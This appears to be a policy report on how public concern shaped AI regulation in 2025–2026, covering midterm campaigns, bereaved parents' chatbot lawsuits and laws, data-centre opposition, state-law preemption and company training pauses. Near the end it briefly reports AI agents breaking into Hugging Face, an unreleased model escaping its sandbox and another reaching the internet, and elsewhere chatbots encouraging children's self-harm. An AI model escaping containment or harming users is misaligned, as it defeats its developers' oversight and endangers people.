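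The Texas result is similarly ambiguous. Abbott had called his state the future "epicenter of AI development," then announced a stop to new data-centre permits as opposition grew, but he still lost the election. Perhaps the issue mattered little to voters, or perhaps they agreed with Hinojosa that his pause was one "in name only." His reversal does show that a politician may give in to public anger before an election.

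The campaign also changed how some winners talk about AI. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia accused technology billionaires of building bunkers while warning that AI "risks human extinction." Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, was one of the biggest beneficiaries of money from the industry-funded network Leading the Future. He appealed to family welfare, saying AI might cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids." The network also supported Byron Donalds, the incoming Republican governor of Florida, who then came out for state AI regulation.

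Most of the specific promises are about harmful products or data centres. Representative Valerie Foushee, one of Public First's main beneficiaries, promised to regulate chatbots, though she also wanted federal technical standards for generative AI. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Republican the group backed, has a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks, which comes closer to frontier development. The voters who elected them were not choosing between a cap on AI training and no cap.

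### What turns concern into action

Battiston and colleagues thought their results explained why politicians had avoided AI. The public held moderate views, and discussing AI seemed to demobilise people. Two years later, Democrats campaigned hard against data centres and won. The researchers had tested general claims about the economy, while the candidates promised to stop particular data centres.

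Some explanations of why movements grow focus on circumstances. *Where is the AI safety movement?*, an article in Waging Nonviolence by a writer from Social Change Lab, lists five: a shared grievance, a triggering event, leaders with a good story, resources, and a political system open to change. The writer thought at the time that AI had not yet had its triggering event and that people were still more infatuated with AI than afraid of it. By the end of 2026, campaigners had a widespread grievance, a real break-in, tens of millions of dollars in election money and an incoming Democratic Congress, though arguably still no well-known leader. Yet the marches remained small, so the explanation probably also lies in what happens to each worried person.

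In *Potentials, Networks, Motivations, and Barriers* (1987), Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema studied why people in a Dutch community did or didn't join a mass demonstration against cruise missiles in 1983. About three-quarters of the people they interviewed sympathised with the demonstration, but only about 4% went. Some sympathisers never received an appeal, many who did weren't motivated to go, and others meant to go but didn't. It is therefore normal for few sympathisers to act, even when a movement is large enough to fill a city, and low turnout at an AI protest would not prove that people are indifferent.

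Ron Theusch, the truck driver, did not believe that acting would achieve anything. In *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (2000), Kim Witte and Mike Allen pooled earlier experiments, mostly on health. Frightening messages changed behaviour most when they also convinced people that the recommended action would work and that they could take it. Without that confidence, strong fear tended to make people defensive. This is a simpler explanation for failed extinction warnings than terror management theory, and it suggests a different remedy, in which a campaign could keep the warning but give better evidence that a letter or a vote has changed something.

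People also need someone to ask them to act, preferably someone they know. Doug McAdam's *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986) compared volunteers for the 1964 Freedom Summer, a dangerous campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi, with people who had applied and then withdrawn. Both groups believed strongly in the cause, but those who went had more ties to other volunteers. *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (2012), by Robert Bond and colleagues, tested Facebook reminders to vote. A plain reminder had no detectable effect on turnout. One that included pictures of friends who said they had voted raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points, or about 4,000 extra voters per million people who saw it.

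A clear task also helps. For *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation Upon Attitudes and Behavior* (1965), Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave students booklets about tetanus. The more frightening booklet made students more inclined to get vaccinated. But only about 3% of those who read a booklet alone got the injection, compared with about 28% of those who also received a campus map and help choosing a time. The study was small, and getting vaccinated is easier than marching against a technology company and has a more obvious personal benefit.

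The campaigns against data centres have all of these features. Neighbours ask each other to vote, voting takes a few minutes, and a majority can block a data centre. The stakes are also local and personal, so the free-rider argument implies that people will act. Together, these features probably explain the 40 victories better than any message does.

Campaigns on frontier AI supply less. ControlAI's online tool makes writing to a legislator very easy, but the request usually comes from a stranger in a video. Supporters also have little evidence that their messages work, since emails seem to have won few of the signatures from lawmakers. Stop the AI Race offers a clear task too, but a marcher has to believe that her presence will help persuade every major AI company, or the governments of both the United States and China. Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer at the November rally, defended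 the size of the demand by arguing that any company or country that slows down alone loses the lead.

Irreplaceable is better placed to recruit people through people they know, because its founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions. Many union members already know the colleague who would ask them to come. The organisation only launched in August 2026, so a turnout of two dozen at one of its 50 sites two months later is a poor guide to how many people it could mobilise.

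Sanders plans to reintroduce his superintelligence bill in January 2027, which gives these groups something more specific to ask for. A union official could ask ten colleagues to call the same senator about the bill in the same week. Persuading them that the calls could work would be harder, because the bill would still have to get past the Senate and President Trump.

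## What parents' campaigns over chatbots have changed

Bereaved parents have influenced legislators much more than the marchers have. They blamed companies by name and asked for protection for other people's children, and by September 2026 California had a law named after one of their sons. Their campaign is the clearest real-world test of the family-welfare appeal. It also tests the hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to limits on frontier AI.

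### From two deaths to a Senate hearing

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after a long relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. She later told senators that she was the first person in the United States to bring a wrongful-death suit against an AI company over a child's suicide (Nhando 2026, *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*). In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The ruling made such suits a more serious threat to companies.

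Adam Raine, who was 16, died in California in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, had not known he was in crisis. *Their teenage sons died by suicide*, from The Public's Radio, reports that they found long conversations with ChatGPT on his phone after his death. They sued OpenAI in late August. Their complaint alleges that the company's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, but that the company never ended a session or alerted his parents. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times.

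The lawsuits brought both families national press coverage. On 16 September 2025, Garcia, Matthew Raine and a mother using the name Jane Doe testified before a Senate subcommittee. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) calls it lawmakers' first major hearing on chatbot safety. Garcia said of Character.AI, "The goal was never safety. It was to win a race for profit" (CADE's *Parents tell congress AI chatbots put children at risk*). Raine said he hoped that "by speaking out we can prevent the same suffering for families across the country" (Bloomberg Government's *Parents Slam OpenAI, Character.AI Over Safety in Senate Hearing*, 2025). He wanted OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw the model Adam had used.

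### What companies and lawmakers did next

OpenAI promised parental controls a week after the Raines sued, and released them on 29 September. Raine's written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record* (2025), cite a Washington Post columnist who got around the controls within minutes. By September 2026 OpenAI also had ChatGPT for Teens, which applies automatically when the company's system estimates that a user is under 18. Users cannot turn off its basic protections, according to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*.

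Character.AI made a bigger change, announcing on 29 October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November.

Legislators produced a long list of measures, of which these are the main ones:

| Date | Measure | Main content | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2025 | California SB 243 | Suicide-prevention protocols for all users; for known minors, a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human, and steps to prevent sexually explicit material | Law |
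| 13 October 2025 | California AB 1064 | A ban on offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexual conversation | Governor's veto |
| 28 October 2025 | Federal GUARD Act | A ban on companion chatbots for minors, with age checks and criminal fines | Senate committee approval, 22–0, in April 2026 |
| Early 2026 | California ballot measure | A broad set of rules on children's use of chatbots | Sponsors halted it |
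| 10 September 2026 | California SB 1119, "Adam's Law" | Risk assessments before release, independent audits, parental controls and default time limits | Law; most duties start in July 2027 |
| 10 September 2026 | California SB 867 | A four-year ban on toys with chatbots for children under 16 | Law |
| 28 October 2026 | New York companion chatbot law | A ban on 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature for minors, such as claiming to be human | Law from January 2027 |

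California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because he thought it might keep minors off chatbots altogether, but he promised to work on another bill. AB 1064's sponsor, the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media, then joined OpenAI in sponsoring a ballot measure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) reports that other child-safety groups objected to bypassing the legislature, and the two sponsors dropped the measure.

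Under Adam's Law, which followed, a companion chatbot may not carry memories of a child between conversations, and a child may use it for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child or encouraging self-harm.

Congress has been slower. In 2026, senators from both parties introduced at least three chatbot bills besides the GUARD Act. Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz led one based on parental controls. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes another, and News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes a third. None had become law when Congress left for the midterm elections, and the full Senate does not appear to have voted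 on the GUARD Act.

A wider dispute about online safety shows why agreement in principle may not be enough. In June 2026 the House passed an online safety package by 266 votes to 117, but left out the Senate's "duty of care", which would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. The Senate bill's sponsors refused to support a law without that duty. Senator Rand Paul then blocked a quick vote on their version because he thought the duty would lead platforms to censor lawful speech, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*.

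### How much of this the parents caused

The Senate testimony cannot explain why California's legislature passed its first two bills, because both had passed by the time of the hearing. Legislators had introduced them early in 2025, before Adam died. California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) dates its final text to 15 September, the day before the hearing. But Garcia filed her lawsuit before either bill was introduced, and she campaigned for SB 243.

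The timing fits better for the GUARD Act. Two days after the hearing, its chairman, Josh Hawley, demanded documents from five technology companies in letters that mentioned the parents' testimony (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). He introduced the bill with Richard Blumenthal six weeks later. But he might well have proposed something similar without the hearing, because he had already started investigating Meta in August, after Reuters reported that the company's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children.

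Lawmakers often cite the parents as their reason for supporting a bill. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who co-wrote Adam's Law, said that what happened to Adam "is not an edge case; it is a warning," and her colleague Buffy Wicks spoke of parents who had lost a child (Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026)). On their own, these statements are weak evidence of the parents' influence. Politicians gain from standing beside a bereaved mother whatever their reasons for supporting a bill, and Bauer-Kahan had proposed AB 1064 while Adam was still alive.

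The text of Adam's Law is better evidence, because general anger at technology companies probably wouldn't have produced duties so close to one family's experience. The Raines complained that OpenAI had never alerted them, and Matthew Raine told senators it would have been an outrage if the family had never learned the truth. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that sees a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm must alert a parent or connect the child to a crisis line. An operator that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot must keep the relevant records for at least three years.

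That anger still helped. In August 2026 Meta settled claims by dozens of states that it had harmed young users. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026) puts the settlement at up to $17.1 billion, and Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) puts it at up to $18 billion. The next month, Newsom signed Adam's Law at the same event as several social media bills. New York's chatbot law takes its age-check system from the state's earlier law on addictive feeds, as The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* explains.

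Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and complains that many copy age checks and blanket bans that had already failed for social media. She warns against moral panic and writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that takes money from technology companies. If she is right about the copying, legislators had remedies ready before they heard from the parents.

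The parents' lawsuits also gave the companies a financial reason to change. OpenAI promised its controls after the Raines sued but before the testimony. Character.AI announced new safety measures on the day Garcia sued, before most people had heard of her. Its later limits on minors came a day after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, while several families were suing it, so legal and political pressure are hard to separate. The company settled with Garcia and other families in January 2026. A lawsuit can push a company to change without persuading the public, so these changes are only modest evidence that public appeals work.

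The public noticed the cases. In focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues, participants repeatedly mentioned Sewell and Adam as examples of the worst that could happen. The researchers also attribute a rise in searches for "AI regulation" in late August 2025 to the coverage of Adam's death, but this is weak evidence. The Reuters report on Meta had appeared two weeks before, and the super PAC network Leading the Future launched in the same week as the Raines' suit. Either of those events could also have led people to search.

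An earlier death attracted much less attention. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023, three months before Sewell. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that her family learned only from a police analysis of her phone that Character.AI's chatbots had drawn her into sexual conversations. The family sued in September 2025, her mother, Cynthia Montoya, approached lawmakers, and Colorado's chatbot bill followed in February 2026. This is some evidence that accidents are not all that matters, because Juliana's death had little effect until her family made it public. But chatbots were also much less familiar in 2023, which may partly explain the delay.

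The parents probably made legislators act sooner and gave them specific duties to write into law. Legislators were unusually receptive because years of argument about social media had already persuaded both parties that technology companies could harm children.

### Why legislators listened

Each family spoke about a particular boy, held a particular company responsible and asked for safeguards that a legislator could put in a bill. Stone's British message test and Tabi Ward's experiment with stories about single victims both suggest that people respond to messages like this.

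Children's safety also appeals to both parties. California's Senate passed Adam's Law by 39 votes to 0. Democrats and Republicans at the signing talked about their own experiences as parents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). A Republican could support the GUARD Act without accepting a general case for regulating AI, and several senators voted for it despite doubts about its age checks (Newsmax, *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids*, 2026).

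The remedy was also narrow enough for companies to accept. OpenAI publicly supported Adam's Law on the day Newsom signed it. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) opposed an earlier draft unless legislators amended it, but called it "an important step in the right direction". Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors a chatbot that was foreseeably capable of specified harms. Of all the California bills, AB 1064 came closest to making companies prove their products safe before release, which is what campaigners want for frontier AI.

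Companies had more influence over the details than over whether there would be a law. Adam's Law built on the framework in the abandoned ballot measure, which the company that the Raines were suing had helped to design. The bill then became milder in places. The version that went to committee in July required operators to send their audit reports to the attorney general, but under the final law the attorney general must request a report and have cause to do so. The July version also required operators to alert a parent within 12 hours in cases of substantial risk, while the final law lets them connect the child to a crisis line instead. Some of this may be better drafting, since a parent can be the source of the danger.

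Montoya had a worse experience in Colorado. A sponsor of the state's bill had told her she could give input, but his office went silent for weeks and legislators introduced the bill without her. An anonymous source told NPR that Google had worked on the bill with a local non-profit, and a Republican legislator said a Google lobbyist had asked them to sponsor it. The law exempts 12 categories of chatbot, including those inside search engines and those designed mainly for developers. One critic thinks ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could all claim an exemption. The law also requires only "technically feasible" measures to keep sexual content from minors. Montoya's lawyer thinks this leaves companies to decide what is feasible.

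Sean Camacho, one of the sponsors, replied that the law was about chatbots that groom children or talk them into self-harm, and that ordinary commercial uses needed exemptions. NPR's interviewees found similar language in bills in at least ten states. Olson's argument predicts this, because even when a mother persuades a legislator to want a chatbot law, a company can pay people to work on the law's definitions for months.

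### Whether the laws reach frontier AI

As official summaries and press reports describe them, these measures do not limit how capable a model a company may train. Adam's Law applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users in California. It requires a risk assessment before release, covering harms that result from a child's use of the chatbot. A company could train a far more powerful system and use it internally without having any duties under this law. If the law had applied in July 2026, it would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were not a companion chatbot and no child was using them.

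The law may affect training slightly. Its restrictions on the use of children's personal information could keep some conversations out of training data, and a company might retrain a model to flatter children less, though it could use a filter instead. Neither change would make the underlying model less capable. SB 243 and the GUARD Act deal with what chatbots tell users and who may use them. New York's law lets the state seek to shut down a chatbot, according to Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026), but only for violating its rules on children.

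Adam's Law includes versions of three tools that supporters of the everyday-harms strategy hoped to use later on frontier AI: safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. California now plans to have outside bodies evaluate the safety risks of AI models more generally, but under separate bills, which Anthropic supported and Newsom signed a day earlier. Nothing in the history of those bills so far suggests that the parents' campaign produced them.

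The same politicians sometimes work on both chatbots' harm to children and the risk of an AI catastrophe. Less than two weeks after the parents testified, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a bill that would require developers of the most advanced AI to submit it for federal evaluation before release. The two senators had already published a plan to license powerful AI models in September 2023, before any of these families had sued. So the idea predates the hearing, though the hearing may have given them a better opportunity to act.

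There is also little sign that pressure over children has made companies more careful in general. Ten months after OpenAI introduced parental controls, its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI supported Adam's Law, while its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the super PAC network that opposed Alex Bores, co-author of New York's RAISE Act. Brockman's donations were personal, but they show that a senior executive can accept rules for children and still fight the sponsors of rules for frontier models.

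Some parents have supported those rules too. In December 2025 more than 150 parents, some of whom had lost children to what they saw as the harms of chatbots and social media, wrote to New York's Governor Kathy Hochul urging her to sign the RAISE Act without changes. Two advocacy groups organised the letter, so it does not show that the parents took up the subject unprompted. It is still the best evidence that people who start out worried about harm to children will back a law on frontier AI when asked. Hochul signed a weaker version that month. The original would have banned companies from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm, but even that version would have let them train one.

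## Data centres, state AI laws and company pauses

The chatbot laws cost AI companies fairly little. The companies have more at stake in disputes over where they may build data centres, whether states may regulate AI, and how fast to train new models. In all three, companies or governments changed their plans or policies in 2025 and 2026 while many citizens were objecting. The objections may or may not have caused these changes, so it helps to ask in each case what would probably have happened without them.

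### How residents stop a data centre

American local governments control most land use. A developer who wants to build a data centre on farmland usually needs the council to rezone the site or grant a special permit, and the council normally has to hold a public hearing first. Residents can pack the hearing, sue if officials gave too little notice, and vote out councillors who approve the project. They can also press for a moratorium, a temporary stop on applications while officials write rules. In November 2026, residents in some places voted on data centres directly and nearly always backed limits.

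A dispute near Tucson, Arizona, shows what these tools can do. In June 2025 the supervisors of Pima County voted 3–2 to sell and rezone 290 acres for Project Blue, a data-centre complex planned by Beale Infrastructure. Beale also wanted Tucson to annex the land so the city would supply its water. Arizona Luminaria, a local news site, then found a county document naming Amazon Web Services as the intended user, a fact officials had kept from the public. Residents crowded into public meetings, many of them angry about using so much water and power in a desert. On 6 August the city council unanimously refused the annexation.

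Beale kept the site in the county and switched to a cooling system that needs much less water. In December, the state utility regulator approved its contract with the local electricity company. Without the protests, the council might well have annexed the land. The protests therefore changed the terms of the project but had not stopped it by the end of 2025.

Opponents elsewhere have organised quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later. Some governments now act before any developer applies. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that New York's Governor Hochul launched a statewide moratorium on the largest new data centres and that Cleveland's council approved a temporary pause.

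Texas paused grid approvals for new data centres in August 2026, but a developer without a grid connection can still generate its own power. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) reports that many of the largest cloud companies are already turning to gas plants on their own sites. A pause like Texas's may delay some projects but only change where others get their electricity.

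### What the counts include

Most national figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, which counts projects that local opposition blocked or delayed. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that the first quarter had the largest concentration of such projects on record. PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* puts the total for all of 2025 only slightly higher than that quarter's. The latest count, from a different organisation, Relae, covers only projects that stopped. Relae found 16 in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

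| Period | Compiler | Projects | Estimated value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | Data Center Watch | – | $156 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | At least 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| July–September 2026 | Relae | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |

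Relae left out delays, so the drop from 45 to 16 does not mean that opposition faded. In an earlier Data Center Watch report covering two years, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, blocked projects accounted for only $18 billion of the $64 billion, and delayed projects for the rest. If the same share held in early 2026, opponents blocked about $37 billion of projects and delayed the other $93 billion.

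Developers also abandon projects because they cannot get power, finance or customers, and those who were going to withdraw anyway may blame the neighbours. A formal refusal is much better evidence that opposition mattered. In Relae's count, local governments refused seven projects and ended four more with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. So opposition probably decided most of the 16, though a council can also turn down a bad proposal that nobody protested.

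### Bills, water and noise, or fear of AI

The earlier Data Center Watch report found that opponents mostly had local concerns, such as higher utility bills, water use, noise, property values and loss of green space. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted in Fortune, objected that the cost of improving the electricity network goes "to the people, the consumers of the utility." Few opponents in the survey published by Talking Points Memo mentioned distrust of AI.

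These motives affect how long the opposition will last. A company can pay for power lines, use less water or build further from houses. Meta recently signed an agreement with the utility Entergy Louisiana that Entergy claims will save its other customers $20 billion over 20 years. An offer like that may satisfy someone who objects only to her electricity bill, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks the company is building a machine that could kill her children.

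Whatever the motive, refusing a data centre would slow frontier AI if it left a developer short of computing power. Suppose a company needs five large sites and applies for eight. If councils refuse three, the company can still build the five it needs, perhaps later and at greater cost. If they refuse five, it has only three sites and must delay a training run, use less computing power or look abroad. Opposition can therefore have little effect on training for years and then suddenly begin to matter.

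There is little sign that it has reached that point. The largest cloud companies expect to invest about $745 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and companies that were running out of places to build would probably be cutting their plans. The $745 billion isn't directly comparable with the value of blocked projects, because it includes chips for existing buildings, while a project's value may cover many years of construction. Many data centres also serve ordinary cloud customers, so blocking one may not affect frontier training.

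Companies may also build first and deal with objections afterwards. Elon Musk's Colossus 2, one of the largest AI data centres now operating, drew power from 59 gas turbines without permits, and the pollution reached mainly Black communities in Mississippi. The neighbours' complaints came too late to stop the site from opening.

A developer could not escape a national moratorium by moving to the next county. Several leading House Democrats called for one in November 2026. Such a moratorium could still push construction overseas, and it would not stop companies from training new models in the data centres they already have.

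### The fight over state laws

Preemption matters because nearly all American law on frontier AI comes from the states. In spring 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a large budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

Senators opposed the ban less strongly than the margin suggests. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed a compromise with Ted Cruz, then withdrew because she thought it would leave children and creative artists unprotected. After that, the ban was likely to fail, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Much of the organised opposition came from officials with their own powers to defend, including 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Ordinary citizens may have made it easier for these officials to speak out, but nobody has shown that letters from the public decided the vote.

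Without opposition, the ban would probably have become law with the rest of the budget bill three days later. Even then, the Senate's version was tied to federal broadband money, so a rich state such as California could have turned down the money and kept its laws.

Supporters tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill later that year and failed again. President Trump then acted without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that his executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some broadband funds to states with "onerous" AI laws.

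Pressure of this kind can work without a new statute, as it did in Colorado even after opponents of preemption had won in Congress. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024, and both the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a law based mainly on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the replacement dropped "many important safety and testing requirements."

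The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, has been one of the main lobbyists for a single national standard. It estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure relies on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA also opposes individual state bills. In May 2026, it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

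Anthropic's part is harder to classify. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* says that a draft federal bill the company was promoting leaked in October 2026, and that one of its main lobbyists then promised to revise the section on state laws. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that by the end of November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling," with states free to go further in most areas. Criticism after the leak may have changed the company's position, though Amodei had already opposed the ten-year ban in 2025.

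### Where preemption stands

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a compromise draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. It would also have required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) adds that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

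In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would stop states from imposing new duties on them for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would not affect state laws that protect minors.

After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan began rewriting it. Her new outline would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes and that she may go ahead without him. The new version would also add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help to build their successors, a direct concern of campaigners against superintelligence.

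Governors from both parties asked Congress in November to preserve state authority over consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. They were willing to leave national and international risks to Washington. That division would protect state chatbot laws better than state laws on frontier AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, takes a similar view but objects to freezing state laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel, as Keith (2026) reported on 2 December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

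Congress has not passed a law preempting state AI laws. From January the Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, too few to overcome a Republican filibuster on most bills or override a Trump veto. If neither side can pass its own version, the states will keep regulating AI.

### Frontier laws that companies could accept

California passed the first of the current frontier laws, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who disclose dangers. Unlike the chatbot laws, it covers some risks from models that companies use only internally. Companies still don't need the state's permission to train larger models.

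Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Governor Newsom signed it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the version Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, while asking for a federal law. Illinois added a frontier law in 2026, and California added the bills on outside evaluation that Anthropic supported.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a year before he signed SB 53. Scott Wiener wrote both bills. Besides its shutdown requirement, SB 1047 would have exposed developers of the largest models to lawsuits if they failed to take reasonable care against catastrophe, and most of the industry fought it. SB 53 replaced those duties with transparency and reporting requirements and won the support of a leading developer. Public concern about AI changed little between the two decisions, according to Pew Research Center's figures,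 so it cannot easily explain the different outcomes. The bills' content and the companies' reactions explain them better, although Newsom had also commissioned an expert report in the meantime.

A law can be useful even if companies support it. SB 53 may uncover dangers that lead to stronger rules, and a company that endorses reporting will find it hard to object when the state requires it. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, distrust the companies' motives. In 2025 he accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would hold back its competitors.

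The economist Alex Tabarrok is less suspicious. According to UA.News, he argues that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, whereas AI regulation is being argued over in public. He also argues that business loses power as an issue becomes more politically important. This resembles the reply to Olson that votes win when the public is paying attention. It applies better to the 2026 elections than to SB 53, which few voters were following.

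### Does the public block better than it builds?

The fights over data centres and preemption both seem to support the common claim that public opinion is better at blocking political measures than at creating them. Part of the reason is that a bill must clear several stages and can fail at any of them. Suppose a bill has a 70% chance at each of four stages, which gives it a 24% chance of becoming law. Opponents who cut its chance at one stage to 10% reduce its overall chance to 3%, while supporters who make one stage certain raise it only to 34%.

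But most bills fail even when the public ignores them. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about 12%, so a bill's failure is poor evidence that the public blocked it. The repeated failure of federal preemption is stronger evidence, because the president and much of the industry wanted it and his party controlled both houses of Congress. But governors and attorneys general contributed as much to that failure as voters did.

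The 131 new laws also show that legislators can make rules when they want to. Connecticut passed its AI law over the industry's objections, and California passed chatbot laws after parents campaigned for them. But the rules that the public has helped to create have mostly concerned products, children or construction.

Anyone defending existing law needs to win at only one stage, whether they are residents opposing a rezoning or AI developers opposing SB 1047. Companies need permission to build a data centre but not to train a model inside it, so residents have the advantage in disputes over construction, and companies have it when campaigners ask for a limit on training. If the law required a licence for large training runs, campaigners would have the advantage, because they would need to persuade only the licensing body to refuse.

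### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, marchers in San Francisco demanded a conditional pause, which addresses the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Suppose two companies would each gain 3 if both slowed down and 1 if both raced, while a company that raced alone would gain 5 and leave its rival with nothing. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would gain more if they slowed down together than if they both raced. A company that promises to pause only if its rival does avoids the risk of stopping alone.

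Executives described the same problem that month. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported growing agreement among AI developers that progress might soon have to slow, but also that no company could afford to go first. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless held back some training on their own, without waiting for each other:

| 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long | Main reason |
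|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, longer for its largest planned run | AI agents had escaped a test environment |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A model had gained limited internet access |
| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | More time for security and alignment |

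Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, when the model learns from a huge amount of data. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

None of these pauses was the promise the marchers had asked for. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "pacing does not mean halting model training". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, which is closer to what the marchers wanted than anything his company had done alone.

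The delays were also short. If the length of task an AI system can do doubles every four months, as in the earlier example, a six-week delay would set progress back by about a third of one doubling, and probably less in practice. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which would make up some of the lost time. Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

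### Incidents and faster progress

Incidents involving its own models best explain OpenAI's pauses in training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, linked the August pause to an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from other computers. In September the company stopped training again after another model got onto the internet. It resumed on 1 October after cutting frontier training off from the internet, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

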